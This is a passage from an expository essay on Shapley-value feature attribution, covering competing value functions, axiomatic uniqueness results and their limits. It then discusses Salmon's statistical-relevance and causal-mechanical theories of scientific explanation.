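No method can reach zero error, because part of an input does not fully determine the output. The drug data had only ten yes-or-no features, so Frye and colleagues could find enough exact matches to calculate the lowest possible error, which was 0.0436. The surrogate's error was very close to this minimum. The surrogate needed about a tenth as many runs of the model as the generative method, but it has to be retrained for every new model. The interventional method was bound to do worse, because this measure tests how well a method estimates the observational value function.

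Another of their experiments is more persuasive because its correct answer does not depend on either value function. They simulated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In 99% of the cases, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were close to one of these values and the rest were close to the other. They trained a model that detected these outliers perfectly, and counted an explanation as correct if the first five features got the five largest attributions. The interventional explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The observational explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level.

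The interventional method failed because mixing a row of zeros with a row of ones creates an outlier, so the baseline for "normal" included many artificial outliers. This is close to a worst case, since outlier detectors are designed to respond to broken correlations, but fraud detection and equipment monitoring models are often designed to do the same.

Frye and colleagues also showed that if a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, the observational v(S) is the probability of the outcome given the features in S, so the attributions don't depend on how the model works. They checked this on the drug data by training a separate random forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions to predict whether people had used LSD. Dividing the accuracy of these forests among the features gave almost the same result as averaging the observational attributions of one forest trained on all ten features.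 This is useful for studying drug use, but it is a drawback for auditing a model, because two excellent models that work differently will get the same attributions.

### Restricting interventions to the manifold

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) criticises both kinds of value function and proposes a compromise. The proposed function multiplies the model's output for each edited row by the probability density of that row, so improbable combinations of feature values count for little.

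But this changes what the attributions explain. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics give a counterexample with two independent, normally distributed features and the model f(x) = exp(x₁²/2). The joint density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2). Multiplying it by the model's output cancels x₁ and leaves only x₂, so x₁ gets no credit even though it is the only feature the model uses.

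Blöbaum and Minorics had earlier argued with Janzing for the interventional value function. The new proposal, ManifoldShap, keeps the interventions but ignores their unrealistic results:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in \mathcal{Z}\right]$$

Z is the region of inputs that count as realistic, for example those whose density is above some threshold or those that a trained classifier labels as real. We edit the rows as before, discard those outside Z, and average the model's output over the rest.

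In the hospital example, ManifoldShap discards the pregnant men. A pregnant woman's attributions are +30 for pregnancy and 0 for sex under all three models. But a man, whose score is 10 points below average, gets −5 for his sex and −5 for not being pregnant, even with the pregnancy-only model. If we write "man" into every row and discard the pregnant men, only patients who aren't pregnant remain, so sex is again informative about pregnancy.

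Taufiq and colleagues measured this trade-off with two features that had a correlation of 0.85 and a model whose output was simply the first feature. They counted how often each method gave the unused second feature more credit than the first. Interventional attributions never did, ManifoldShap did in 4% of cases, and observational attributions did in more than 30%. They then added five times the second feature to the model's output outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. After this change, interventional attributions gave the second feature more credit in more than half of cases and ManifoldShap in about 10%, the lowest share of any method they tested.

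These results depend on where the user draws the boundary, and the data do not determine the right choice. As the region grows, ManifoldShap moves closer to the interventional attributions, so correlations affect the credit less but unrealistic inputs affect it more.

### What impossible inputs can reveal

Chen, Janizek and colleagues acknowledge that interventional attributions use impossible inputs, but still consider them the best choice for most applications, where the goal is to explain the model itself. On this view, a model is a function defined on every input, and its behaviour on unusual inputs is part of what it learned. Taufiq and colleagues hold instead that a model is characterised mainly by its behaviour on the data manifold, and much of the dispute stems from this difference.

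The wider view is useful when the inputs may change. If the hospital starts to record transgender men as male, some of its male patients will be pregnant. The sex-first model will give them a score of 10, which could be dangerous if pregnancy raises their risk as much as it does for women. Before the change, interventional attributions differed between the two models, while observational attributions were identical.

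Still, the hospital could not tell from an attribution of +10 for sex what was wrong. Entering a record for a pregnant man and reading the model's score would be quicker and clearer. The hospital could also choose which unusual inputs to test, whereas an interventional attribution averages over whatever combinations the editing produces, including impossible ones such as six-foot infants.

No value function can avoid the problem entirely. Suppose a model predicts ice cream sales from the day's temperature, given in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. One version uses only the Celsius figure and another uses only the Fahrenheit figure, and they make the same forecast on every real day. If unused features must get zero, Fahrenheit gets zero in the first version and Celsius gets zero in the second. If models that agree on every real input must also get the same attributions, both features get zero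 in both versions, and the attributions cannot add up to the difference between a hot day's forecast and the average. Observational attributions add up because they give credit to the figure the model does not use. Interventional attributions also add up, but they depend on the model's forecasts for impossible inputs, such as a day that is both 30 °C and 32 °F.

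## What the Shapley axioms prove and what they leave open

Two of the conflicting demands in the ice cream example, that attributions add up and that unused features get zero, resemble axioms of Shapley's theorem. Researchers often cite the theorem as the reason to prefer Shapley values, because it shows that only one rule satisfies all its axioms. But the theorem is about games, and a model defines a game only after somebody chooses a value function.

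### Four axioms and one rule

Let φᵢ(v) be player i's share in the game v, and suppose that a coalition with no members earns nothing. For a model, this means subtracting the base value from every coalition's worth. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, state the theorem in its usual modern form, with four axioms:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
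|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to what all the players earn together. | Σφᵢ(v) = v(N) |
| Symmetry | Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares. | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v) |
| Null player | A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0 |
| Additivity | A player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of their shares in each. | φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) |

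Shapley's original version had three axioms because it combined efficiency and the null player condition. Many papers call a null player a "dummy".

The proof breaks a game into simple pieces called unanimity games. The unanimity game for a group R, written u_R, pays 1 to any coalition that includes every member of R, and 0 to any other. In the lender's game, measured from the base value, the job is worth 20, low debts are worth 15, and the two together are worth 45. The first two amounts account for 35 of the 45, so the game is

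$$v = 20\,u_{\text{job}} + 15\,u_{\text{debts}} + 10\,u_{\text{both}}$$

Every game can be broken up in exactly one such way. We start with single players and work up to larger groups, giving each group what is left of its worth after subtracting the amounts given to the smaller groups inside it. Game theorists call these amounts Harsanyi dividends.

Any rule that obeys the four axioms must divide a single piece, c times u_R, in the same way. Players outside R add nothing, so they get nothing (null player). The members of R are interchangeable, so they get equal shares (symmetry). The shares must add up to c (efficiency), so each member gets c divided by the size of R. A player's share in the whole game is the sum of their shares in the pieces (additivity). The job gets 20 + 5 = 25 and low debts get 15 + 5 = 20, as in the lender's chart. The axioms therefore determine every share, so only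 one rule can satisfy them. Shapley's formula satisfies all four, so it must be that rule.

### Replacing additivity with monotonicity

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, showed that one condition, strong monotonicity, can replace both additivity and the null player axiom. Under this condition, if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's share must be at least as large too. A player who makes the same contributions in two games therefore gets the same share in both, and the proof uses only this consequence.

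We can see how it works by building up the lender's game, starting with 10u_both. The job and low debts are interchangeable there, so symmetry and efficiency give them 5 each. Adding 20u_job does not change what low debts contribute to any coalition, so they still get 5. The total is now 30, which leaves 25 for the job. Adding 15u_debts does not change what the job contributes, so it keeps its 25. The total is now 45, which leaves 20 for low debts. We have reached the same answer without assuming that shares add across games.

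Another way to derive the Shapley value uses "balanced contributions", which Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) discuss in *Shapley values for feature selection*. This condition requires any two players to gain the same amount from each other's presence. The job would get 20 on its own, and low debts would get 15. Together they get 25 and 20, so each gains 5.

Lundberg and Lee based their theorem about SHAP on Young's. Their "local accuracy" is efficiency applied to a model, so the base value and the attributions must add up to the output. Their "consistency" is strong monotonicity, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, its attribution must not fall. Their third property, "missingness", gives zero attribution to features missing from the original input, so it makes no difference for an applicant who filled in the whole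 form.

This list leaves out symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee wrongly said they could derive from the other properties. Suppose two players are worth 1 each alone and 3 together. van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, points out that if the second player always joins first, the shares are 2 and 1. This fixed order satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, but the players are interchangeable, so symmetry requires shares of 1.5 each. Sundararajan and Najmi had earlier given a counterexample with three features. The mistake doesn't affect the SHAP values themselves, and van Batenburg proves a corrected theorem that includes symmetry. But anyone who wants uniqueness has to defend symmetry as a separate assumption.

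### A theorem about games, not models

Any rule that assigns a number to every coalition defines a game, so a single model and a single applicant can produce many games. In the coin example with q = 0.9, the observational attributions were 0.3 and 0.2, and the interventional ones were 0.5 and 0. Each pair is the only one that satisfies all four axioms for its own game. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one game to the other.

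Lundberg and Lee limited their uniqueness claim in this way, but readers told that SHAP values are the unique fair attributions can easily miss the limit.

Sundararajan and Najmi say much of the confusion arises because two functions are involved, the model f and the value function v. The axioms concern v, while users usually care about f. For example, the second coin is a null player in the interventional game but not in the observational one. The null player axiom holds in both games, but only the interventional game guarantees an attribution of zero for a feature the model does not use.

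We can restate each axiom as a demand on the model and see which value functions meet it:

| Demand on the model | Single baseline | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attributions add up to the output minus the reference output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unused features get zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| When we add two models, their attributions add | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Features that the model treats alike, with equal values, get equal attributions | If their baseline values are equal | If the background treats them alike | If the background treats them alike |

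The second row, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Dummy, distinguishes the observational value function from the other two. They trained a lasso on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but observational attributions also gave credit to the other seven.

They also say that observational attributions fail to add across models, but their example does not show this. It has one model that uses only y, another that uses only x, and a third that is the sum of the two. They give y an attribution of 22.5 in the first, 0 in the second and 13.25 in the third. The first two figures come from games whose only player is the feature the model uses, and the third comes from a game with both features as players. If both features are players in all three games, y gets 11.25 in the first and 2 in the second, which add up to the 13.25 it gets in the third.

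By stating the axioms for models, Sundararajan and Najmi can prove a new uniqueness theorem. Apart from some technicalities, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies efficiency, additivity (in a slightly stronger form), Dummy, symmetry and two further conditions. The first is that changing a feature's units does not change the attributions. The second, demand monotonicity, is that raising a feature must not lower its attribution if the model's output never falls when that feature rises.

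Observational attributions can violate demand monotonicity. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model 100x + y with three equally common cases, in which (x, y) is (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). When x = 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output, but y's attribution falls from about +16 to about −8, because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, and x adds far more to the output than y does.

But a rival method, integrated gradients, has its own uniqueness theorem. It works for models with smooth outputs, such as neural networks. It moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values, and credits each feature with the change in output that its own movement produces along the way. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if we replace demand monotonicity with "proportionality", integrated gradients becomes the only method that satisfies the axioms. Proportionality requires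 that if a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the features' values.

The model (x₁ + x₂)³ outputs 216 at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients attributes 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, a ratio of 5 to 1, while baseline Shapley attributes 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂. Each method is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, so uniqueness is not a reason to prefer either.

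The Dummy axiom cannot settle the older dispute between value functions either, because it is an obvious requirement only if we want to know which inputs the model uses. Even someone who accepts every axiom for Baseline Shapley still has to choose the baseline.

### Does a prediction have to be divided?

A harvest has to be divided among the landlord and peasants who share it, but the 45 points that the lender's applicant scored above average do not have to be divided among the features. Sundararajan and Najmi treat efficiency as part of the definition of the problem: if we want to apportion the whole difference, the shares must add up to it. This is reasonable as a definition, but it assumes that the difference can be apportioned. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions that assumption because, when features interact, we might not expect their importance to be additive. Lewontin had raised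 a similar objection to dividing the effects of interacting causes.

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) take the opposite view in *Beyond Shapley Values*. They consider efficiency the critical axiom for explaining models, because it ties the attributions to the quantity we want to explain, and they think the other axioms provide little justification. They are right that a user can do more with numbers that add up to a known total than with scores on an arbitrary scale. But many bad explanations also add up, such as one that gives all 45 points to the job or one that divides them in proportion to the length of each feature's name.

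Kumar and colleagues object to dividing the total at all in some cases, using an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A beetle grows unusually long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. If we ask why this beetle has long wings when another does not, Lipton holds that the temperature is a better explanation than either mutation, because neither mutation is necessary. Suppose the beetle has both mutations, and a coalition is worth 1 if it includes the temperature and at least one mutation. This is the same game as the one with a left glove and two right gloves, so the temperature gets two thirds and each mutation gets a sixth. The temperature gets the largest share, but Kumar and colleagues argue that picking out the relevant contrast is a different task from splitting the outcome among all the factors.

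Lundberg and Lee offered some evidence that people find Shapley splits natural. They told 52 people a story about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and won $5, a dollar for each correct answer by the highest scorer. The participants' divisions of the credit agreed much better with SHAP, which gives the men $3, $2 and $0, than with other attribution methods. This supports the Shapley value as a fair way to share winnings, but the winnings were money that had to go to somebody. Another 30 people divided a sickness score that was 5 for a fever or a cough alone and 2 for both together. For a patient with both, any rule that obeys efficiency and symmetry gives each symptom 1, so this task could not test the remaining axioms.

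### Deciding who the players are

Symmetry is hard to dispute when the players are people, because each person counts once. Features do not come in such natural units. Kumar and colleagues consider what happens to observational attributions when we add an exact copy of a feature. Suppose the lender's form also asks whether the applicant gets a regular payslip, and everyone with a steady job does. The model's scores don't change, but there are now three players:

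| Features on the form | Job | Payslip | Low debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 25 | – | 20 |
| Three | 11.7 | 11.7 | 21.7 |

Low debts now have the longest bar in the chart. The two copies together get only 23.3 points, compared with 25 for the job feature before it was copied. Low debts gain because they are now more likely to be added after the applicant's employment is known, when they contribute 25 points instead of 15. Kumar and colleagues point out that if one of the copies were a sensitive feature, two fairness audits of effectively the same model could reach different results.

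The background can also break the symmetry between features. Sundararajan and Najmi give the model x + y, where each feature is either 1 or 2 and the two are independent. The model treats the features identically, but when both are 2, their attributions are 1 − p and 1 − q, where p and q are the proportions of cases in which x and y are 2, so the feature with the rarer value gets more credit. This makes sense as an explanation of a departure from the average, but a user could easily conclude that the model gives one feature more weight.

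Without symmetry, many other rules are possible. Il Idrissi and colleagues show that any weighted average over the orders of joining gives shares that add up to the total. The Shapley value gives every order the same weight. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops symmetry so that causes can join before their effects. We can also keep the dividends but divide them unequally. In the lender's game, we could split the 10 points for having both features however we like, so the job could get anything from 20 to 30.

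Il Idrissi and colleagues stress that no way of dividing the total can correct a badly chosen value function. One of their own examples counts against this. A model adds two independent features, and a third feature, which the model does not use, has a correlation of 0.8 with the first. The Shapley values divide the variance of the model's output into shares of 34%, 50% and 16%. Another rule, "proportional marginal effects", uses the same coalition values and gives 50%, 50% and 0%. The value function gives the unused feature credit for its correlation with the first, and changing only the division rule removes that credit.

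The axioms can also be a poor guide to which features to keep in a model, as Fryer and colleagues argue. In one of their examples, three passengers share a taxi and have Shapley shares of 1, 3 and 6. We get these shares if the passengers live along one route and would pay 3, 7 and 10 alone. All three split the first 3, the last two split the next 4, and the last passenger pays the final 3. Suppose instead that the passengers are features and the fares measure how well a model predicts with them. The third feature alone achieves 10, as much as all three together. The other two are therefore redundant, but the Shapley value still gives them 4 of the 10 points.

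In *Explaining by Removing* (2020), Ian Covert, Lundberg and Lee compare attribution with methods that select a set of features. Selection methods satisfy versions of symmetry and the null player axiom, but apparently not of efficiency or additivity, and the properties they satisfy don't determine a unique method. This limit on the axioms is sensible, because ranking features by SHAP value is a different task from deciding which ones can be dropped.

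### Why should attributions add across models?

Additivity has a practical justification. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, so additivity lets us explain each tree separately and average the results. Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that because an attribution forces a model into a linear summary, it should preserve whatever linear structure the model already has.

Kumar and colleagues reply that the sum of two games has little meaning in general. They quote a game theory textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein that describes additivity as "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. Without additivity, we could give null players nothing and divide the total equally among everyone else. The lender's applicant would then get 22.5 points for each feature. In a linear model, every feature that moved the output at all would get the same credit,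 so we would learn very little about the model.

Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity prevents this for linear models, but show that Shapley values behave just as badly for some other models. If a model multiplies independent features that each have a mean of zero, every coalition except the full one has an expected output of zero. All the features therefore get equal shares, whatever their values. For example, if x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Yet adding 0.1 to x₂ would double the output, while adding 0.1 to x₁ would raise it by only 1%. Equal shares are defensible as an explanation of how the output came to differ from zero, since it needed both features, but they don't help someone who wants to know which input to change.

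Two results in game theory make additivity easier to defend. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that it is enough to apply the axioms to the sums and differences of a single game's subgames, the games that some of its players could play without the rest. A defender of SHAP therefore does not have to claim that attributions should add across unrelated models. Young's result replaces additivity with a condition that is easier to motivate. Dividing the total equally among the non-null players violates this condition. If we remove the 15u_debts piece from the lender's game, the job's contributions stay the same, but its equal share falls from 22.5 to 15.

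Still, monotonicity also concerns the game, and people can misread it as a claim about the model. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the models √x + y and x + y when x is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, independently of y. The second model responds more strongly to x throughout this range. But when x = 2, its attribution is about 0.03 in the first model and 0 in the second, because 2 is exactly average. This is consistent with monotonicity, since x contributes less to every coalition in the second game. A feature can therefore get a smaller attribution in a model that relies on it more heavily.

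### Models with several outputs

Many models predict several things at once, and software normally explains each output separately. Biccari and colleagues prove that if efficiency has to hold for every output, the four axioms don't allow related outputs to share credit. The model they study predicts a person's age, sex and metabolic risk from 75 measurements, mostly from blood tests. Under the axioms, a feature's attribution for age can depend only on the game for age.

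The proof through unanimity games makes this less surprising. We only need to change c from a single number to a list of numbers, one for each output. The members of R then divide each number equally, and credit never moves from one output to another. Biccari and colleagues claim only that joint explanations must violate at least one axiom, not that they are impossible.

Other recent work adds requirements for particular uses. *Explaining Risks* (2025) starts from Baseline Shapley and adds monotonicity axioms for financial models, where people often know in advance which way a factor should push the result. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) places requirements on the value function itself, including that a feature should get zero if and only if it is irrelevant in a precise logical sense. The four original axioms guarantee neither direction. Attributions that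 satisfy them can give credit to an unused feature, as in the coin example, and can give zero to a feature the model uses, such as one at its average value in a linear model.

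## Salmon's statistical-relevance model and why he gave it up

The requirement that irrelevant features get zero credit has a precedent in the philosophy of science, where irrelevant facts caused trouble for Carl Hempel's theory of explanation, the leading one in the 1960s. Hempel held that we explain an event by arguing that we should have expected it, with at least one general law among the premises. For example, a crystal of rock salt turned a flame yellow because it was a sodium salt, and all sodium salts turn flames yellow. If the law is only statistical, the premises must make the event highly probable, as when John Jones recovered quickly from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin, and almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin.

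Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, replied with another story about John Jones, who took his wife's birth control pills regularly for a year and did not become pregnant. We can deduce this from the law that every man who regularly takes the pills avoids pregnancy. The premises are true, and the deduction is valid and would fail without the law. But it does not explain why Jones did not become pregnant, because men do not become pregnant with or without the pills. Statistical laws have the same problem. Almost all colds clear up within a week after a dose of vitamin C, but they clear up just as often without it.

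A valid argument stays valid if we add an irrelevant premise. But when we offer a fact as an explanation, we imply that it made a difference, so an irrelevant fact makes the explanation wrong. Salmon saw that Hempel could add a rule against such premises, and suggested how to word it. But he thought the real mistake was to treat explanations as arguments. He proposed that to explain an event is to assemble the factors statistically relevant to it.

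### The model

Salmon took a request for explanation to have the form "Why does this member of A have the property B?" Here A might be people with strep infections, and B might be quick recovery. A factor C is statistically relevant to B within A if

$$P(B \mid A, C) \neq P(B \mid A)$$

Statistical relevance depends on the choice of A. Birth control pills are relevant to pregnancy among women but not among men, whose probability of pregnancy is zero whether or not they take the pills.

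Woodward and Ross, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, set out the model in three parts. An explanation of why some member of A has B consists of:

1. the prior probability of B within A, P(B | A) = p;
2. a homogeneous partition of A into cells C₁, …, Cₙ, with the probability of B in each cell, P(B | A, Cᵢ) = pᵢ;
3. the cell to which this member belongs.

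A partition is homogeneous if every cell has a different probability and no further relevant factor could split any cell. Salmon's formal statement lists only the cells, their probabilities and the cell the individual belongs to, but he treats the prior probability as the starting point of every explanation.

The strep example shows how this works. Suppose that penicillin helps only patients whose strain is not resistant to it, that nothing else affects recovery, and that 1,000 patients divide as follows:

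| Penicillin | Strain | Patients | Recover quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Ordinary | 400 | 90% |
| Yes | Resistant | 100 | 40% |
| No | Ordinary | 400 | 40% |
| No | Resistant | 100 | 40% |

In all, 600 patients recover quickly, so the prior probability is 60%. The last three rows have the same probability, so they form a single cell. In Shalizi's restatement of the rule, two combinations of factors belong in the same cell if they give the outcome the same probability.

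Suppose Maria had an ordinary strain of strep, took penicillin and recovered quickly. On Salmon's model, the full explanation is that 60% of strep patients recover quickly, that the rate is 90% for treated patients with an ordinary strain and 40% for everyone else, and that Maria was a treated patient with an ordinary strain. This explanation doesn't assign penicillin a share of the rise from 60% to 90%, whereas a Shapley attribution would.

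Dividing the patients by penicillin alone would not be enough, because the 80% who recover quickly among those who took it come from a mix of people with a 90% chance and people with a 40% chance. Maria's cell should not be divided further by eye colour, since the rate would be 90% for every colour. The same rule excludes Jones's pills, because a man's probability of pregnancy is the same whether or not he takes them.

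Salmon also measured how far a population is from being homogeneous. His measure is four times the variance of the cell probabilities across the population. It is 0 if no relevant partition exists, and 1 if half the members are certain to have the property and the other half are certain not to. In the strep example, 400 patients have a probability 30 points above the average and 600 have one 20 points below it, so the degree of inhomogeneity is

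$$4\,(0.4 \times 0.3^2 + 0.6 \times 0.2^2) = 0.24$$

Outside invented examples, we rarely know that a partition is homogeneous. Researchers might discover another factor that separates the treated patients who recover quickly from those who don't. If we suspect that such a factor exists but don't know what it is, Salmon calls the class "epistemically" homogeneous. True homogeneity requires that no such factor exists, discovered or not. Descriptions such as "patients who recovered" don't count as factors, because we can apply them only if we already know the outcome.

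### Barometers and storms

A sudden drop in a barometer reading makes a storm more probable, but it does not explain the storm. The philosopher Michael Scriven used this example to argue that explanation requires causes, not just correlations. Salmon thought he could account for the example with statistics alone, using an idea from Hans Reichenbach called screening off.

Suppose the atmospheric pressure falls sharply on 100 days out of 1,000. Storms occur on 80% of those days and on 10% of the others. The barometer is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the weather.

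| Days | Chance of a storm |
|---|---|
| All days | 17% |
| The barometer drops | 45% |
| The pressure falls | 80% |
| The pressure falls and the barometer drops | 80% |

Once we know that the pressure fell, the barometer reading makes no difference. The reverse is not true. If we know only that the barometer dropped, learning that the pressure really fell raises the chance of a storm from 45% to 80%. In general, D screens off C from B within A if

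$$P(B \mid A, C, D) = P(B \mid A, D) \neq P(B \mid A, C)$$

Salmon's rule was that if one factor screens off another, only the first belongs in the explanation. He thought he could use this rule to choose among possible explanations of a case of measles, such as the spots, contact with an infected person and the virus itself. The rule seemed to exclude mere symptoms without any mention of causes.

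### Improbable outcomes

Hempel's theory leaves improbable events unexplained, because no argument can show that we should have expected them. Salmon's model explains them in the same way as probable ones. Paresis, a brain disease, develops only in people with untreated latent syphilis, and only in a small percentage of them. The syphilis is relevant because it raises the probability of paresis above zero, so it belongs in the explanation even though the probability stays low.

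An explanation can lower the probability of the event it explains. Salmon imagines a game that uses two biased pennies equally often. The first lands heads 90% of the time and the second 10%, so the overall chance of heads is 50%. If a toss lands heads and we learn that the player used the second penny, the probability of heads falls from 50% to 10%. Salmon still counts the use of that penny as an explanation of the result. If the class of tosses with that penny is homogeneous, there is nothing more to find out, and the correct account is that an improbable event happened.

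The same facts can also explain opposite outcomes. One in ten treated patients with an ordinary strain does not recover quickly. The explanation of that outcome has the same prior probability, the same partition and the same cell as the explanation of Maria's. Hempel's theory rules this out, because no set of premises can make both an event and its absence highly probable.

Salmon accepted this consequence, though he knew many people would find it hard to believe. If a process is truly random, nothing beforehand distinguishes the cases that turn out one way from those that turn out the other, so we understand both equally well. Radioactive atoms are the best example. If an atom in an alloy of uranium and lead decays, we can say that it was a uranium atom and give the tiny probability that such an atom will decay in the next minute. According to current physics, no other fact would let us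 predict which uranium atom will decay.

Woodward and Ross also raise the possibility that a statistical theory explains the probabilities and not the individual outcomes. On this view, we can explain why patients like Maria have a 90% chance of quick recovery, but not why she was among the 90%. This seems closer to what people usually mean by explanation. Someone who asks why Maria recovered often wants to know what set her apart from the patients who didn't, and some of those patients are in her own cell.

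### Two causal stories with the same frequencies

Salmon argued that an explanation of this kind gives every relevant factor and the right odds for a bet, and asked, "What more could one ask of an explanation?" By the end of the essay, however, he wrote that he would have serious misgivings about the model if nobody could analyse causation in statistical terms, because explanation and causation seemed so closely related.

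The lender example shows why relevance relations are not enough. In the original version, savings lead people both to buy homes and to repay their loans, and owning a home has no effect on repayment.

Now suppose instead that owning a home leads people to save, perhaps because they need money for repairs, and that having savings leads them to repay. Half the applicants own homes, and savings are again four times as common among owners, at 80% against 20%. All the frequencies are the same as before, but a gift of homes would have a different effect:

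| | Savings cause both | Homes cause savings, which cause repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment among owners | 82% | 82% |
| Repayment among non-owners | 58% | 58% |
| Repayment with savings, whether or not they own a home | 90% | 90% |
| Repayment without savings, whether or not they own a home | 50% | 50% |
| Repayment if everyone received a home | 70% | 82% |

In both stories, savings screen off home ownership from repayment. Under Salmon's model, the explanation of why an applicant repaid therefore includes savings but not home ownership in either story. That is right if savings are a common cause, but in the other story it omits home ownership, which is an indirect cause of repayment.

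Woodward and Ross point out more generally that a common cause and a causal chain can produce the same relevance relations. Philosophers therefore say that relevance relations underdetermine causal ones. A larger sample would not help the lender, because the problem would remain even if we knew every frequency exactly. Knowing whether people had bought their homes before they started saving would help, but that is a fact about timing, not about relevance.

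Salmon had already met a version of this problem in 1971. Two actors eat the same spoiled food and fall ill, and the theatre cancels the performance. The food should explain their illness and the cancellation should not. But in ordinary circumstances the food does not screen off the cancellation, because even if we know the actors ate spoiled food, news of the cancellation makes it more likely that both are ill.

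To get around this, Salmon imagined an experiment in which someone decides whether the performance goes ahead without regard to the actors' health, using substitutes if necessary. The cancellation then makes no difference to the probability that the actors are ill. This gives the right answer, but it relies on an intervention because the ordinary frequencies did not show which event was the cause.

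### Causal processes and interactions

Salmon (1997) recalled in *Causality and Explanation* that he had turned to a new theory, the causal-mechanical model, because he was convinced that causation is essential to scientific explanation and that statistical relations alone cannot account for causation. He had presented the model in *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984). In this model, we explain an event by tracing the physical processes and interactions that led to it, and sometimes also those that make it up.

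A causal process is one that can carry a mark. If a pitcher scuffs a baseball with sandpaper, the scuff stays on the ball as it flies. A spot of light moving across a wall cannot carry a mark. If we hold a filter in front of one part of the wall, the spot is dimmer there but regains its brightness as it moves on. A causal interaction occurs when two processes meet and each changes in a way that lasts, as when two cars collide and dent each other. On this account, the barometer does not explain the storm because no causal process runs from the instrument to the weather.

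Salmon kept the partition from the earlier model. Woodward's *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation* describes the new model as having two stages. We first find the relevant factors and divide the population into homogeneous cells, which Salmon now called the statistical-relevance basis. We then explain those statistics by causal processes and interactions. In this version, relevance relations supply evidence for causal claims, but only those claims explain the event. Salmon still held that we can explain improbable events, such as the decay of a particular carbon-14 atom within a short time.

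In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, a history of the subject, Salmon presented the new view as a small change to Hempel's wording. Hempel had written that science shows *that* events fit into a network of laws, but Salmon preferred to say that it shows *how* they fit into a network of causes.

The model works best for simple physical systems such as colliding balls. Woodward and Ross point out that nobody could trace the paths of the 6 × 10²³ molecules in a mole of gas. Physicists instead explain the behaviour of the gas with assumptions about how the molecules' speeds are distributed. Even a complete list of the molecules' paths would not show that a great many other sets of paths would have led to the same pressure.

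### Chalk and momentum

A more damaging objection applied even to colliding balls. Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, describes a pool player who chalks her cue and strikes the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into a corner pocket. The stroke gives the cue ball both momentum and a spot of blue chalk, and the ball carries both to the collision. Each is a mark in Salmon's sense, and either would show that the moving ball is a causal process. But only the momentum helps to explain why the eight ball went in. If we trace the processes and interactions, we learn which objects were involved but not which of their properties mattered.

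Hitchcock also used the birth control pills example against Salmon's causal-mechanical model. When Jones swallows a pill, it interacts with his body, so the case includes many genuine causal processes and interactions. Nothing in the model makes them irrelevant to his not becoming pregnant. The model therefore lets in irrelevant facts, the same flaw that had led Salmon to reject Hempel's theory.

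By this time Salmon had changed his definition of a causal process, partly to avoid claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. A process now had to transmit a conserved quantity, such as momentum or electric charge, rather than be able to carry a mark. Hitchcock showed that this did not solve the problem, because the cue ball transmits electric charge as well as momentum, and its charge is irrelevant to where the eight ball goes.

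### What Salmon kept

In 1997 Salmon accepted Hitchcock's criticism. He wrote that "statistical relevance relations, in the absence of connecting causal processes, lack explanatory import", and that causal processes without relevance relations lack it too. He admitted that he had concentrated on the first claim and neglected the second.

One of his examples shows relevance without a connecting process. A businesswoman usually takes the 8:00 bus to work and makes herself instant coffee. On the days she takes the 7:00 bus instead, she arrives to find freshly brewed coffee and a visiting colleague. Taking the early bus is statistically relevant to both the coffee and the colleague's visit, but no causal process connects it to the brewing. The common cause is an appointment her secretary made by telephone the day before.

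A baseball breaking a window illustrates the other half of the claim. When the ball hits the window, the players' shouts and countless air molecules also reach the glass through genuine causal processes. We leave them out of the explanation because windows seldom break when only shouts and ordinary air reach them.

By 1997, therefore, Salmon saw relevance as an indispensable part of the explanation itself, whereas in 1984 he had treated it mainly as evidence for causes. But he did not return to his 1971 view that relevance is enough.

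The combined view gives the right answer for Jones and for the pool player. The pills reach Jones's body but make no difference to his chance of becoming pregnant. The cue ball carries chalk into the collision, but a chalked ball is no more likely to sink the eight ball than a clean one with the same momentum.

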